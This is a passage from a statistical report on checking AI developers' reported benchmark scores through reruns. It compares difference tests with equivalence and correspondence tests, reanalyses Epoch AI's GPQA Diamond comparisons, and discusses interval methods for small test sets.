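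Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, more than 5% of flagged disagreements can be false. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021), in *How best to quantify replication success?*, describe earlier work by Schauer and Hedges that measures the share of "failed to replicate" verdicts that are wrong. That share depends on how common real disagreements are. If 90 of 100 reruns have no true gap and the other 10 have a true gap of 9.7 points, which the prediction interval detects 80% of the time, it will flag about 4.5 reruns with no true gap and 8 with one. About 36% of its flags will therefore be false. Under the containment rule, with equally noisy runs, about 62% would be. A flagged gap is therefore a reason to look for the cause before accusing anyone.

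The checker also has to decide in advance whether to count gaps in both directions or only one. Leek and colleagues treated a replication effect above the prediction interval as a success, reasoning that a stronger effect supports the original claim. In a test of a dangerous capability, a higher rerun score is the more worrying result. A checker who keeps the same cut-off but flags only higher rerun scores halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5%.

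### Epoch AI's comparison of eight reported scores

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. From each of eight developers, it chose the best-performing model that it had run on the test, among models released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed.

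Epoch used a one-sample z-test, treating its own score as the true average and its own standard error as the spread of reported scores around it:

z = (reported score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

For GPT-5 this gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would count as a significant difference, so the test is equivalent to the containment rule. The last column below, calculated from Epoch's standard errors, shows the smallest gap that the test would detect with 80% power.

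| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | −1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | −1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | +0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | −2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 5.6 |
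| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 7.6 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | +2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 | 7.6 |

None of the differences is significant. Epoch concludes that most reported scores are close to its own and that systematic overestimation seems rare. It also finds no sign that developers inflated their scores by majority voting, where a model answers each question many times and the developer scores only the most common answer.

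The test leaves out the noise in the reported score. This omission alone would make the test find disagreement too often, so it can't explain why all eight models passed.

The standard errors have the opposite effect, because they appear to include question-selection variation. Epoch says it calculated them with a method from a 2024 paper. For GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the usual formula, which includes question selection, gives 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.1, 3.2 for DeepSeek R1 and 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, matching Epoch's table. Sampling noise alone would be smaller, about 2.3 points for DeepSeek R1 with a single attempt per question, by Wang's approximation that about half of the total variance is sampling noise. Epoch's other five figures are lower than the usual formula gives, as they would be if Epoch had averaged several attempts at each question and still counted question selection.

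If both sides made one attempt per question, these two departures from the fixed-question method would roughly cancel out, because leaving out the developer's noise halves the variance and including question selection doubles it. With more attempts, they no longer cancel, and Epoch's standard error is too large. If Meta and Epoch had each averaged their Llama 4 Maverick scores over eight attempts per question, the gap's standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the observed gap of 2.8 points would be significant. Epoch's table doesn't give the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether its standard error is too large.

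The gaps also suggest that the standard errors are too large for this purpose, since none of the eight exceeds one standard error. With the right standard errors, about a third of gaps would exceed one standard error by chance alone, and there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the eight did.

Even if Epoch's standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points are taken at face value, the test has 80% power only when the true gap is at least 5.6 to 9 points or so, depending on the score. For Claude Opus 4.1, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from −8.0 to +4.6 points, so the comparison can't rule out that Anthropic's figure was 8 points too high. The results are good evidence against overstatements of ten points or more in these eight scores, but much weaker evidence that developers don't overstate by three or four points, which can be enough to change a model's place in a ranking.

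Epoch acknowledges that the results cover only one model per developer and may not apply to other tests, and that its method wouldn't reveal a systematic bias in its own runs.

### Evidence from replications in other sciences

Social scientists have tested these rules on a far larger set of results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Research teams repeated studies behind 274 published claims from 164 papers. The project applied 13 criteria for a successful replication, although not every criterion suited every paper. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion.

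Some of this spread arises because the criteria test different things. The highest rate came from pooling the original and replication data and testing whether the combined effect was significant. This criterion is easier to meet because every original study in the sample had already found a positive result. Criteria that compare the sizes of the two effects tended to give lower rates, partly because they count a replication as a failure if its effect is either much larger or much smaller than the original. The prediction interval was the most lenient of the interval criteria because it is the only one that allows for error in both estimates.

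Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that the 13 criteria are not interchangeable and that the choice among them should follow from the original study's claim. If the study claimed that an effect exists, the replication should test for an effect in the same way. If it also claimed that the effect has a certain size, the replication should examine whether the two sizes differ meaningfully. By this reasoning, most of the 13 criteria are irrelevant to a rerun of an AI test, because a developer who reports 30% is making a claim about size, and nobody doubts that the model can solve some of the questions.

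Van Aert and colleagues calculated how often six kinds of criteria reach the right answer. They used true correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, either equal in the two studies or one step lower in the replication, and sample sizes typical of SCORE. For each combination, they applied the criteria to a grid of 10,000 possible pairs of results. They assumed that the original result was statistically significant, as 96% of the original results in their data were.

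Three of the criteria compare the sizes of the effects, and the other three compare the studies' conclusions. The simplest of the second group requires both effects to be significant and in the same direction. The sceptical p-value tests whether the replication contradicts a prior belief in no effect just strong enough to cancel out the original finding. The replication Bayes factor compares how well the new data fit the original estimate with how well they fit no effect.

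| Criterion | True effects the same | True effects different |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Often failed, because larger replications had narrow intervals | Passed at most 0.1% of pairs with 556 or more observations in the replication, unless the effects were close |
| Prediction interval or Q test | Passed about 95% if the original estimate had little bias | Passed up to 40% with 97 observations in the original and 10,000 in the replication |
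| Equivalence test | Passed at least 96% with 2,236 observations in the original and 556 or more in the replication; passed none with 97 and 215 | Reliable only with two large samples |
| Same direction, both significant | Passed nearly all at correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 | Passed under 5% for correlations of 0.1 and 0 |
| Sceptical p-value | Passed nearly all at 0.3 and 0.5, but up to 21% when both were zero | Passed up to 22% for correlations of 0.1 and 0 |
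| Replication Bayes factor | Passed nearly all at 0.3 and 0.5 | Passed under 5% for correlations of 0.1 and 0 |

They recommend never using the containment rule to assess replication success. The prediction interval and the Q test worked well only when both samples had over 2,000 observations and the true effect wasn't zero. The criteria that compare conclusions did well at detecting when an effect was absent. But these criteria also count most pairs with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 as agreeing, because both effects are real, so they couldn't show whether a rerun had reproduced a particular score.

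Some of these failures don't apply to AI tests. Journals prefer significant results, so small published studies tend to overestimate their effects, and an accurate replication then looks like a disagreement. An AI developer can publish a score whether or not it differs significantly from anything, though the developer may still choose which of several scores to publish.

The main problem does carry over. SCORE's replications were large, with a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as big as the original. Yet van Aert and colleagues often found too little information to tell whether the original and replication effects were the same size. The precision of a comparison depends on both studies, so a large replication can't make up for a small original study.

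The same limit applies in the worked example. With five attempts per question on each side, the smallest detectable gap is 9.7 points. If the checker alone increases to 20 attempts per question, the gap falls to 7.7 points. Even if the checker made unlimited attempts, it would be 6.9 points, because the noise in the developer's 200 attempts remains. To detect a smaller gap, the checker would need the developer to publish a longer run.

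Van Aert and colleagues recommend running several replications where possible, or setting aside a small original study and relying on the replication. A checker could likewise drop the question of agreement and publish the rerun as the better estimate. They also suggest estimating the effect from both studies together. In the worked example, a simple average of the two runs gives 34%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. That calculation assumes that both runs have the same true rate, which is what the checker wants to establish.

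### A short rerun nearly always agrees

The main objection to this approach is that a checker can get agreement by collecting very little data. If the true gap in the worked example is 10 points, the prediction interval fails to detect it 18% of the time with five attempts per question. A checker who makes only one attempt per question misses the gap 62% of the time. One who runs just 10 of the questions, once each, and compares the results with the developer's on those same questions misses it 87% of the time. The checker could report "no significant difference" after any of these reruns.

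A noisy original score has the same effect. Errington and colleagues observe that the more uncertain the original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. A rerun is therefore less likely to contradict a score based on one attempt per question than a score averaged over twenty attempts. A developer that reports the noisier score and also controls how much access the checker gets can make agreement close to certain.

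Defenders of the difference test can reply that the checker should report the test's power beside the verdict. With the worked example's design, the test detects a true gap of 9.7 points 80% of the time. For the rerun with 10 questions, the gap would have to be about 34 points for the same power, and readers would see that it is a weak check. The checker has to calculate power from the design, not from the observed gap. Power at the observed gap only restates the p-value, and is always about 50% when p is 0.05.

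An interval for the true gap is even more informative. In the worked example it is 8 ± 6.8, or about 1 to 15 points. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with no gap, but the true gap could be anything from trivial to very serious.

This is a good reply, and no one should publish a "no difference" verdict without one of these figures. But it gives up part of the approach's appeal, because a reader who learns that the rerun could detect a 9.7-point gap still has to choose a tolerance to decide whether a smaller gap would matter. Very long runs also require a tolerance. If both sides made 1,000 attempts per question, the gap's standard error would be about a quarter of a point, and the test would flag a true gap of half a point about half of the time. Nobody would change a safety decision over half a point, but the difference test gives the checker no way to ignore it.

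## Agreement as a gap shown to be within a tolerance

A difference test accepts the reported score unless the rerun gives good evidence against it. The alternative is to claim agreement only when there is evidence for it. No amount of data can establish that the true gap is exactly zero (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*), but data can rule out gaps large enough to matter. The checker therefore sets a tolerance first, then tests whether the true gap is smaller.

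The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. A trial with six patients would probably find no significant difference between the two drugs, but that wouldn't prove they are interchangeable. Researchers in other fields often mistake a non-significant result for proof of no difference. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

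### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). It starts by assuming that the two scores disagree, meaning that the true gap is at least the tolerance, Δ, in one direction or the other. To conclude that they agree, the checker has to reject both possibilities. The worked example below uses a tolerance of 10 points.

1. Suppose that the true gap is +10 points. The observed gap of 8 is then (8 − 10)/3.46, or −0.58, standard errors away. Chance would produce a gap of 8 points or less 28% of the time, so p = 0.28.
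2. Suppose instead that the true gap is −10 points. The observed gap is (8 + 10)/3.46, or 5.2, standard errors away, and p is about one in ten million.
3. Take the larger of the two p-values, 0.28. The scores agree only if it is below 0.05, so the rerun fails the test.

With a tolerance of 15 points, the larger p-value comes from (8 − 15)/3.46 = −2.02 and is 0.02, so the rerun passes.

A 90% interval for the gap always gives the same verdict:

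8 ± 1.645 × 3.46 = 2.3 to 13.7 points

The scores agree if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance. This interval extends beyond 10 points but not beyond 15. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each one-sided test allows a 5% error, and a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of falsely declaring agreement, since the true gap can't be both above +10 and below −10. If the true gap is at or beyond the tolerance, the chance of declaring agreement is at most 5%.

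The interval's width also limits how small a tolerance a given design can show agreement within. In the worked example, the interval extends 5.7 points on each side of the observed gap, so the rerun could not pass with a tolerance of 5 points even if the two scores were identical.

The table shows how often each of the two tests accepts the reported score in the worked example, assuming that the developer and the checker make the same number of attempts.

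| Attempts per question on each side | Test | True gap 0 | True gap 5 points | True gap 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | Equivalence, tolerance 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Difference | 95% | 70% | 18% |
| 5 | Equivalence, tolerance 10 | 79% | 42% | 5% |
| 20 | Difference | 95% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | Equivalence, tolerance 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 5% |

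With one attempt per question, the difference test accepts three quarters of the reruns that have a true gap of 10 points, while the equivalence test accepts no rerun, whatever its true gap. With 20 attempts, the difference test usually rejects a true gap of 5 points, which both sides had agreed to tolerate, and the equivalence test usually accepts it. More data makes the equivalence test better at confirming scores whose true gap is within the tolerance, whereas the difference test never confirms more than 95% of them, regardless of the amount of data.

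A checker who is testing a dangerous capability may worry only that the model is more capable than the developer reported. Lakens notes that a researcher can then test against only one limit. In the worked example, this raises the chance of confirming agreement when the model is unchanged from 79% to 89%, at a 10-point tolerance. The observed result would still fail the test, because the rerun score was 8 points higher than the reported one, and a higher score is what the checker is worried about.

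### Four verdicts instead of two

Failing an equivalence test can mean that the scores differ or that there is too little data to tell. In *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*, Steiner, Sheehan and Wong separate these cases with what they call the correspondence test. The checker runs a difference test and an equivalence test on the same gap and combines the results into one of four verdicts.

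| | Gap shown to be within the tolerance | Gap not shown to be within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant difference** | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
| **Significant difference** | Different but within tolerance | Different |

The worked example can produce all four outcomes, depending on the tolerance, the number of attempts and the rerun score. The difference test uses the 95% interval and the equivalence test uses the 90% interval.

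| Attempts per question on each side | Reported score and rerun | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Tolerance 10 | Tolerance 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% and 38% | 1.2 to 14.8 | 2.3 to 13.7 | Different | Different but within tolerance |
| 1 | 30% and 37.5% | −7.7 to 22.7 | −5.2 to 20.2 | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| 100 | 30% and 38% | 6.5 to 9.5 | 6.7 to 9.3 | Different but within tolerance | Different but within tolerance |
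| 5 | 30% and 31% | −5.8 to 7.8 | −4.7 to 6.7 | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The second row is the original example with a single attempt at each question. Forty attempts can't produce exactly 38%, so the checker's score is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. The scores are almost the same as before, but the standard error of the gap is now 7.7 points instead of 3.5. Under a difference test, this would count as agreement. The correspondence test gives "indeterminate", which is right because the data fit both a gap of zero and a gap of 20 points.

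"Different" means that there is a real gap and that the checker hasn't shown it to be within the tolerance. The gap may still be tolerable. In the first row, for example, the true gap could easily be 5 points, which is within the tolerance of 10. To show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, the checker needs an interval that lies wholly outside the tolerance range.

Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% ± 3 over 16 runs. If the 3 points are one standard error, as in Epoch's charts, the 90% interval for the gap runs from −14.9 to −5.1 points, so all of it lies outside a tolerance of 5 points, though only just. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings and added that evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. A gap shown to exceed the tolerance therefore doesn't establish that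 anyone misreported a score.

### Fifteen null results in cancer research

The cancer replication project in the previous section also repeated experiments behind 15 effects that the original papers had treated as null. It counted a replication as a success if neither study found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 met this criterion.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, reanalysed the same 15 pairs. They ran an equivalence test on each study separately to see whether it showed that the effect was close to zero. Their tolerance was 0.74 standard deviations, which a standard textbook on equivalence testing calls liberal. Both studies passed in only 4 of the 15 pairs. Matching the earlier 11 successes would have required a tolerance of more than 2 standard deviations, which is far too large to count as negligible.

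They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a range of possible effects. Only one pair reached the conventional minimum of 3 in favour of no effect in both studies. The two methods disagreed on three effects, all from the same two large studies, with 514 and 1,153 observations. These results are compatible because the data fit an effect within the tolerance, which the equivalence test checks for, but not an effect of exactly zero, which the Bayes factor tests.

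Two of the pairs show what the project's rule missed when it counted both as successes. In one, both studies estimated large effects, but from so few observations that neither was significant, and the equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.75 and 0.88. In the other, both estimates were near zero and more precise, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, so the pair only narrowly failed.

This doesn't mean that the other 11 effects were real. The project had chosen its sample sizes to detect effects, and showing that an effect is absent usually takes more data. Pawel and colleagues also chose their tolerance after the experiments, which they admit is controversial, though the success rate stayed below half for every tolerance up to one standard deviation.

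They compared each effect with zero, while someone checking an AI evaluation compares two scores with each other. But the project's rule has the same fault as a difference test on a short rerun.

### Eight reported scores at a tolerance of five points

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the eight models. It didn't run an equivalence test. The intervals and verdicts below are this report's calculations from Epoch's published scores and standard errors, with a tolerance of 5 points chosen for illustration.

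| Model | Gap | 90% interval for the gap | Smallest tolerance it would pass | Verdict at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | −0.5 | −3.8 to 2.8 | 3.8 | Equivalent |
| GPT-5 | −1.2 | −4.8 to 2.4 | 4.8 | Equivalent |
| Qwen 3 | −0.4 | −4.8 to 4.0 | 4.8 | Equivalent |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.2 | −5.1 to 5.5 | 5.5 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.6 | −5.9 to 2.7 | 5.9 | Indeterminate |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −1.7 | −7.0 to 3.6 | 7.0 | Indeterminate |
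| Mistral Large 2407 | +2.7 | −1.7 to 7.1 | 7.1 | Indeterminate |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −2.8 | −7.4 to 1.8 | 7.4 | Indeterminate |

Three of the eight pass, two of them narrowly. DeepSeek R1 has the smallest gap but fails, because its standard error of 3.2 points is too large for any result to pass. At a tolerance of 7.5 points, all eight would pass. This is more useful than finding "no significant difference" because it puts a limit on how far off the reported scores could be.

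These verdicts depend on Epoch's standard errors, which have the problems described in the previous section. If the standard error for Llama 4 Maverick were really about 1.2 points, as it would be with eight attempts per question on each side, the 90% interval would run from −4.8 to −0.8 and the verdict would be "different but within tolerance". That result would look worse than the current one under a difference test, even though it would rule out a gap of more than 5 points and the current one doesn't.

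### Equal scores with different answers

An equivalence test on two averages concerns only the averages. If a model answers 20 questions correctly that it used to get wrong, and gets 20 wrong that it used to get right, its score stays the same:

net change = share newly right − share newly wrong

total change = share newly right + share newly wrong

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured both quantities for compressed models. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it runs more cheaply, and the people who publish compressed models often describe them as practically identical to the originals. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same test, using public records of the result on each question. In the median comparison, 12.0% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, while the median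 net change in score was 2.2 points. The question-level changes were thus about 5.4 times the net change. (Taking the ratio within each comparison first, and leaving out those with no net change, gives a median of 3.85.)

In 145 of the comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so about a third of the results changed while the score stayed the same.

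A checker can't apply these percentages directly to a rerun, because even an unchanged model gives different answers when it samples them at random. Two single attempts at a question with true success rate x have different results with probability 2x(1 − x), which averages 2σ² over the test. In the worked example, single-attempt runs of an unchanged model should therefore differ on about 24% of the questions. Only a higher rate suggests that the model or the set-up has changed. The checker needs the developer's result on each question to measure this rate.

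The rate of question-level changes also determines how many questions an equivalence test needs, because those changes create the noise in the gap. With one attempt per question and no true gap, the standard error is √(rate/n), where n is the number of questions. In the worked example this is √(0.24/40), or 7.7 points, as before. Singh found that the rate depends little on how hard a test is. The original models scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but compression changed only 4.8% of the results on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU, so an equivalence test on MMLU needs almost three times as many questions.

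At a tolerance of 2 points, 121 of the 1,707 comparisons passed the equivalence test and 390 showed a significant difference. Another 1,207, or 71%, did neither and would be "indeterminate" under the correspondence test. Better compression didn't lower this share, which was 69% among older models compressed by volunteers and 78% among newer ones from a single company. The newer models had changed less, so fewer of them were detectably different, but most of the tests were still too small to establish equivalence. The collection isn't a random sample of compressed models, and many of the comparisons cover only one subject within a larger test.

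Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, official model cards and software documentation. None of them stated a tolerance in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but each was an evaluation result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model retained. None of the 16 came with question-level results for the tests behind the claim. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 sources can't show how common the practice is. But readers can't check a claim of equivalence unless the person making it says how much difference would refute it.

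### A sample-size formula that appears to overstate power

To work out how many questions an equivalence test needs, Singh uses this formula, where r is the rate of question-level changes:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √r / Δ)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each one-sided test. The 0.842 is meant to give 80% power when the true gap is zero, because a normally distributed result falls below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time.

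The formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but TOST requires both to pass. When the true gap is zero, the observed gap can be too high or too low, and each happens 20% of the time. The chance that neither happens is

1 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 60%

So the stated power of 80% appears to be about 60%. For 80% power, each test has to pass 90% of the time, which requires a multiplier of 1.282 instead of 0.842. Lakens uses the larger value, and his table compares the formula's results with exact ones. For two groups and a tolerance of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 69 people per group and the exact calculation gives 70. With 0.842, the formula would give only 50.

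The correction raises every sample size in Singh's tables by about 39%. The requirement for MMLU at a tolerance of 2 points rises from 2,164 questions to about 3,000, and the median over all tests from 1,855 to about 2,570. The correction is needed because Singh's tables assume a true gap of zero, where both of the two tests have a real risk of failing. The smaller multiplier is a good approximation when the true gap is well away from zero, because then only one test has that risk.

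The correction also changes one result of the audit. Of the 11 claims with enough information to assess, Singh judged that 10 rested on enough questions for a 2-point tolerance. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions. Singh estimated that it needed between 1,364 and 4,328, depending on the assumed rate of question-level changes, so it was unclear whether 1,838 was enough. The correction raises the lower figure to about 1,890, which means the claim falls short across the whole range. The other ten still have enough questions. All of these requirements depend on rates that Singh estimated from other models, because none of the papers reported one.

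### Cost, arbitrary tolerances and unconfirmed developers

Most of the data that an equivalence test needs would also be needed for a difference test to detect equally small gaps, which weakens the complaint that equivalence tests need too much. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much data, and a small true gap raises the requirement further because the data then have to separate that gap from the tolerance. In the worked example, 80% power to confirm an unchanged model takes a tolerance of 2.93 standard errors, or 10.1 points, while the smallest gap that the difference test detects with the same power is 2.80 standard errors, or 9.7 points. Reducing the tolerance to 9.7 points at the same power would take only about 9% more attempts on both sides. The difference test seems to need less data because it returns "agree" even when the checker has collected almost none.

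Paying for more attempts can't always solve the checker's problem, however, because the noise in the developer's run remains. Even with unlimited attempts in the rerun, the 90% interval would extend 4.0 points to each side, so the checker could never show agreement within a tolerance smaller than 4.0 points.

A more serious objection is that the choice of tolerance can decide the result. The worked example fails at 10 points and passes at 15, and the data give no reason to prefer either number. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis set the tolerance at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a bad rule for reruns, because a checker with the resources for only one attempt per question on each side would get a tolerance of about 23 points. A later section discusses how to choose a better tolerance.

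*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) partly avoids the need to agree on a tolerance first. Kaplan studied whether further training on harmful advice made models behave worse in general, and wanted to report how much change could remain hidden when a test detected none. The paper therefore gives an "equivalence bound", the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, which readers can compare with their own tolerance. In the worked example the bound is 13.7 points. A regulator who wants a tolerance of 10 points and a developer who would accept 15 can both use that figure.

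The bound also shows when a test is weak. In one part of the study, Kaplan asked the models 35 harmful questions, and the smallest changes in refusal rate it could detect were about 11 to 23 points. Given those figures, the equivalence bound would be at least 6.5 to 14 points even if two models had refused equally often.

Reporting a bound doesn't replace fixing a tolerance in advance, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can always be set just above the bound, such as 14 points for a bound of 13.7. Kaplan compares the results with a reference of 5 points and says that it was not fixed before the measurements. Pawel and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance before the studies begin and then showing how the verdict changes with other values. They also advise against giving the cut-off much weight for a single pair of studies, since p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same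 evidence.

A checker can fail to confirm an honest developer's score. With five attempts per question on each side and a tolerance of 10 points, an unchanged model fails the equivalence test 21% of the time. If every failure were taken to mean that the reported score was wrong, this would be an unacceptable rate of false accusation. The correspondence test largely avoids the problem because the result is "indeterminate" 16% of the time and "different" only 5% of the time, the same false-alarm rate as the difference test on its own.

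An indeterminate verdict can still hurt a developer, especially if it results from the checker's small budget. A hostile checker could even deliberately run too few attempts to confirm the score. The checker should therefore publish the interval and the number of attempts with the verdict, so readers can see whether a longer rerun might have settled the question. Without an indeterminate verdict, "agree" would cover both scores confirmed to within a few points and scores nobody has properly checked. That would be unfair to a developer who published twenty attempts per question and gave the checker enough access to match them.

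## Small test sets: exact intervals and Bayesian probabilities

Every rule so far relies on the normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only for averages of many results. This approximation is reasonable in the worked example, which has 200 attempts in each run and scores well away from 0% and 100%. But some tests of dangerous capabilities consist of one long task that the model attempts ten times, or of questions it almost never solves, and the usual formulas can be very inaccurate for these tests.

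### How the usual interval breaks down

Suppose a model fails a task in all ten attempts. The estimated variance of one attempt is 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, so the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval implies that the model can never succeed, which ten failures can't prove. With one success in ten, the interval is 10% ± 18.6 points, which starts below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with N results, the interval extends below zero for any nonzero score under 1/(1 + N/1.96²), which is 28% for ten results and 9% for 40.

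Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't fix its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If the true success rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that all ten attempts fail and the interval misses the true rate, so this "95%" interval has a coverage of about 65%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage in simulated tests, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals by several methods and repeated the experiment five times. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They show the results for smaller tests on charts, and the other figures below come from an exact calculation using the same set-up.

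| Questions | Actual coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 50% |
| 10 | about 77% |
| 30 | about 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Most of the shortfall comes from tests where the model got everything right or everything wrong. When true rates are spread evenly, every possible number of correct answers is equally likely. With three questions, two of the four possible results are all right or all wrong, and the interval misses the true rate in both cases. With 100 questions, only two of the 101 possible results are all right or all wrong, which lowers coverage by about two percentage points.

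The bootstrap also did poorly. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If all ten results are failures, every new sample also contains ten failures, so the interval again has no width.

Bayesian intervals, explained below, had almost exactly the right coverage, but the simulation favoured them because they assumed that all true rates were equally likely, which was how Bowyer and colleagues had generated the rates. The researchers therefore also tried true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%, while keeping the same assumption in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide when there was little data, but this error soon shrank as the data increased. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual interval.

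### Too few groups

Clustered standard errors for grouped questions are also reliable only with many groups. The paired version sums the deviations from the average gap within each group. If all the questions form a single group, those deviations sum to zero, so the standard error is zero however noisy the runs were. With eight equal groups, the formula understates the variance by an eighth on average, and the estimate is based on only eight numbers. Even if the group averages are normally distributed, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the true average gap only about 89% of the time.

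With eight groups, a standard remedy is to multiply the standard error by √(8/7) and replace 1.96 with 2.36, the value from Student's t distribution, which allows for a poorly estimated variance. In the earlier example of eight batches on separate machines, if the formula gave a standard error of 5 points, the margin on each side would grow from 9.8 to 12.6 points.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which groups of questions varied in difficulty, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval had the right coverage in small tests. A Bayesian model with the same group structure did, though it again had the advantage of matching how they generated the data.

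### Three better intervals for a single score

The usual interval takes its standard error from the observed score, which is why it collapses at zero. The Wilson interval instead tries out each possible true rate θ, with the standard error that θ itself implies. It keeps every θ for which

|s − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/N)

where s is the observed score. After ten failures, a true rate of 20% would have a standard error of 12.6 points, so the observed 0% is 1.6 standard errors away and 20% stays in the interval. A true rate of 30% would put the score 2.1 standard errors away, so 30% is out. Solving for θ gives

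θ = (s + z²/2N ± (z/2N) × √(4N × s(1 − s) + z²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities from the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. The binomial distribution describes the number of successes in N independent attempts with the same success rate. The 95% interval contains every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, and at least a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. Coverage is at least 95% if the attempts are independent, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

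The Beta-Bernoulli method is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the true rate before seeing the data, and updates it to a *posterior*, which describes what the analyst should believe afterwards. With a uniform prior, where every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, k successes in N attempts lead to

true rate ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k)

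The Beta distribution is a family of probability distributions over values between 0 and 1, and statistical software can calculate its percentiles. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% *credible interval*. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior |
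|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9% | 0% to 9% | 0.1% to 9% |
| 12 of 40 | 16% to 44% | 18% to 45% | 17% to 47% | 18% to 46% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, after simulations of tests with 15 to 100 results. The table shows why the choice between the Wilson and Bayesian intervals hardly matters.

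All three methods treat the results as independent attempts with the same success rate. This assumption suits repeated attempts at a single task. If the questions differ in difficulty, the intervals also include variation from the choice of questions, which should not be counted when a rerun uses the same questions.

Even repeated attempts at one task may not be independent, for example if a slow server affects several of them. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents. A model that allows for extra variation fit much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. When there is extra variation, even a Clopper-Pearson interval is too narrow.

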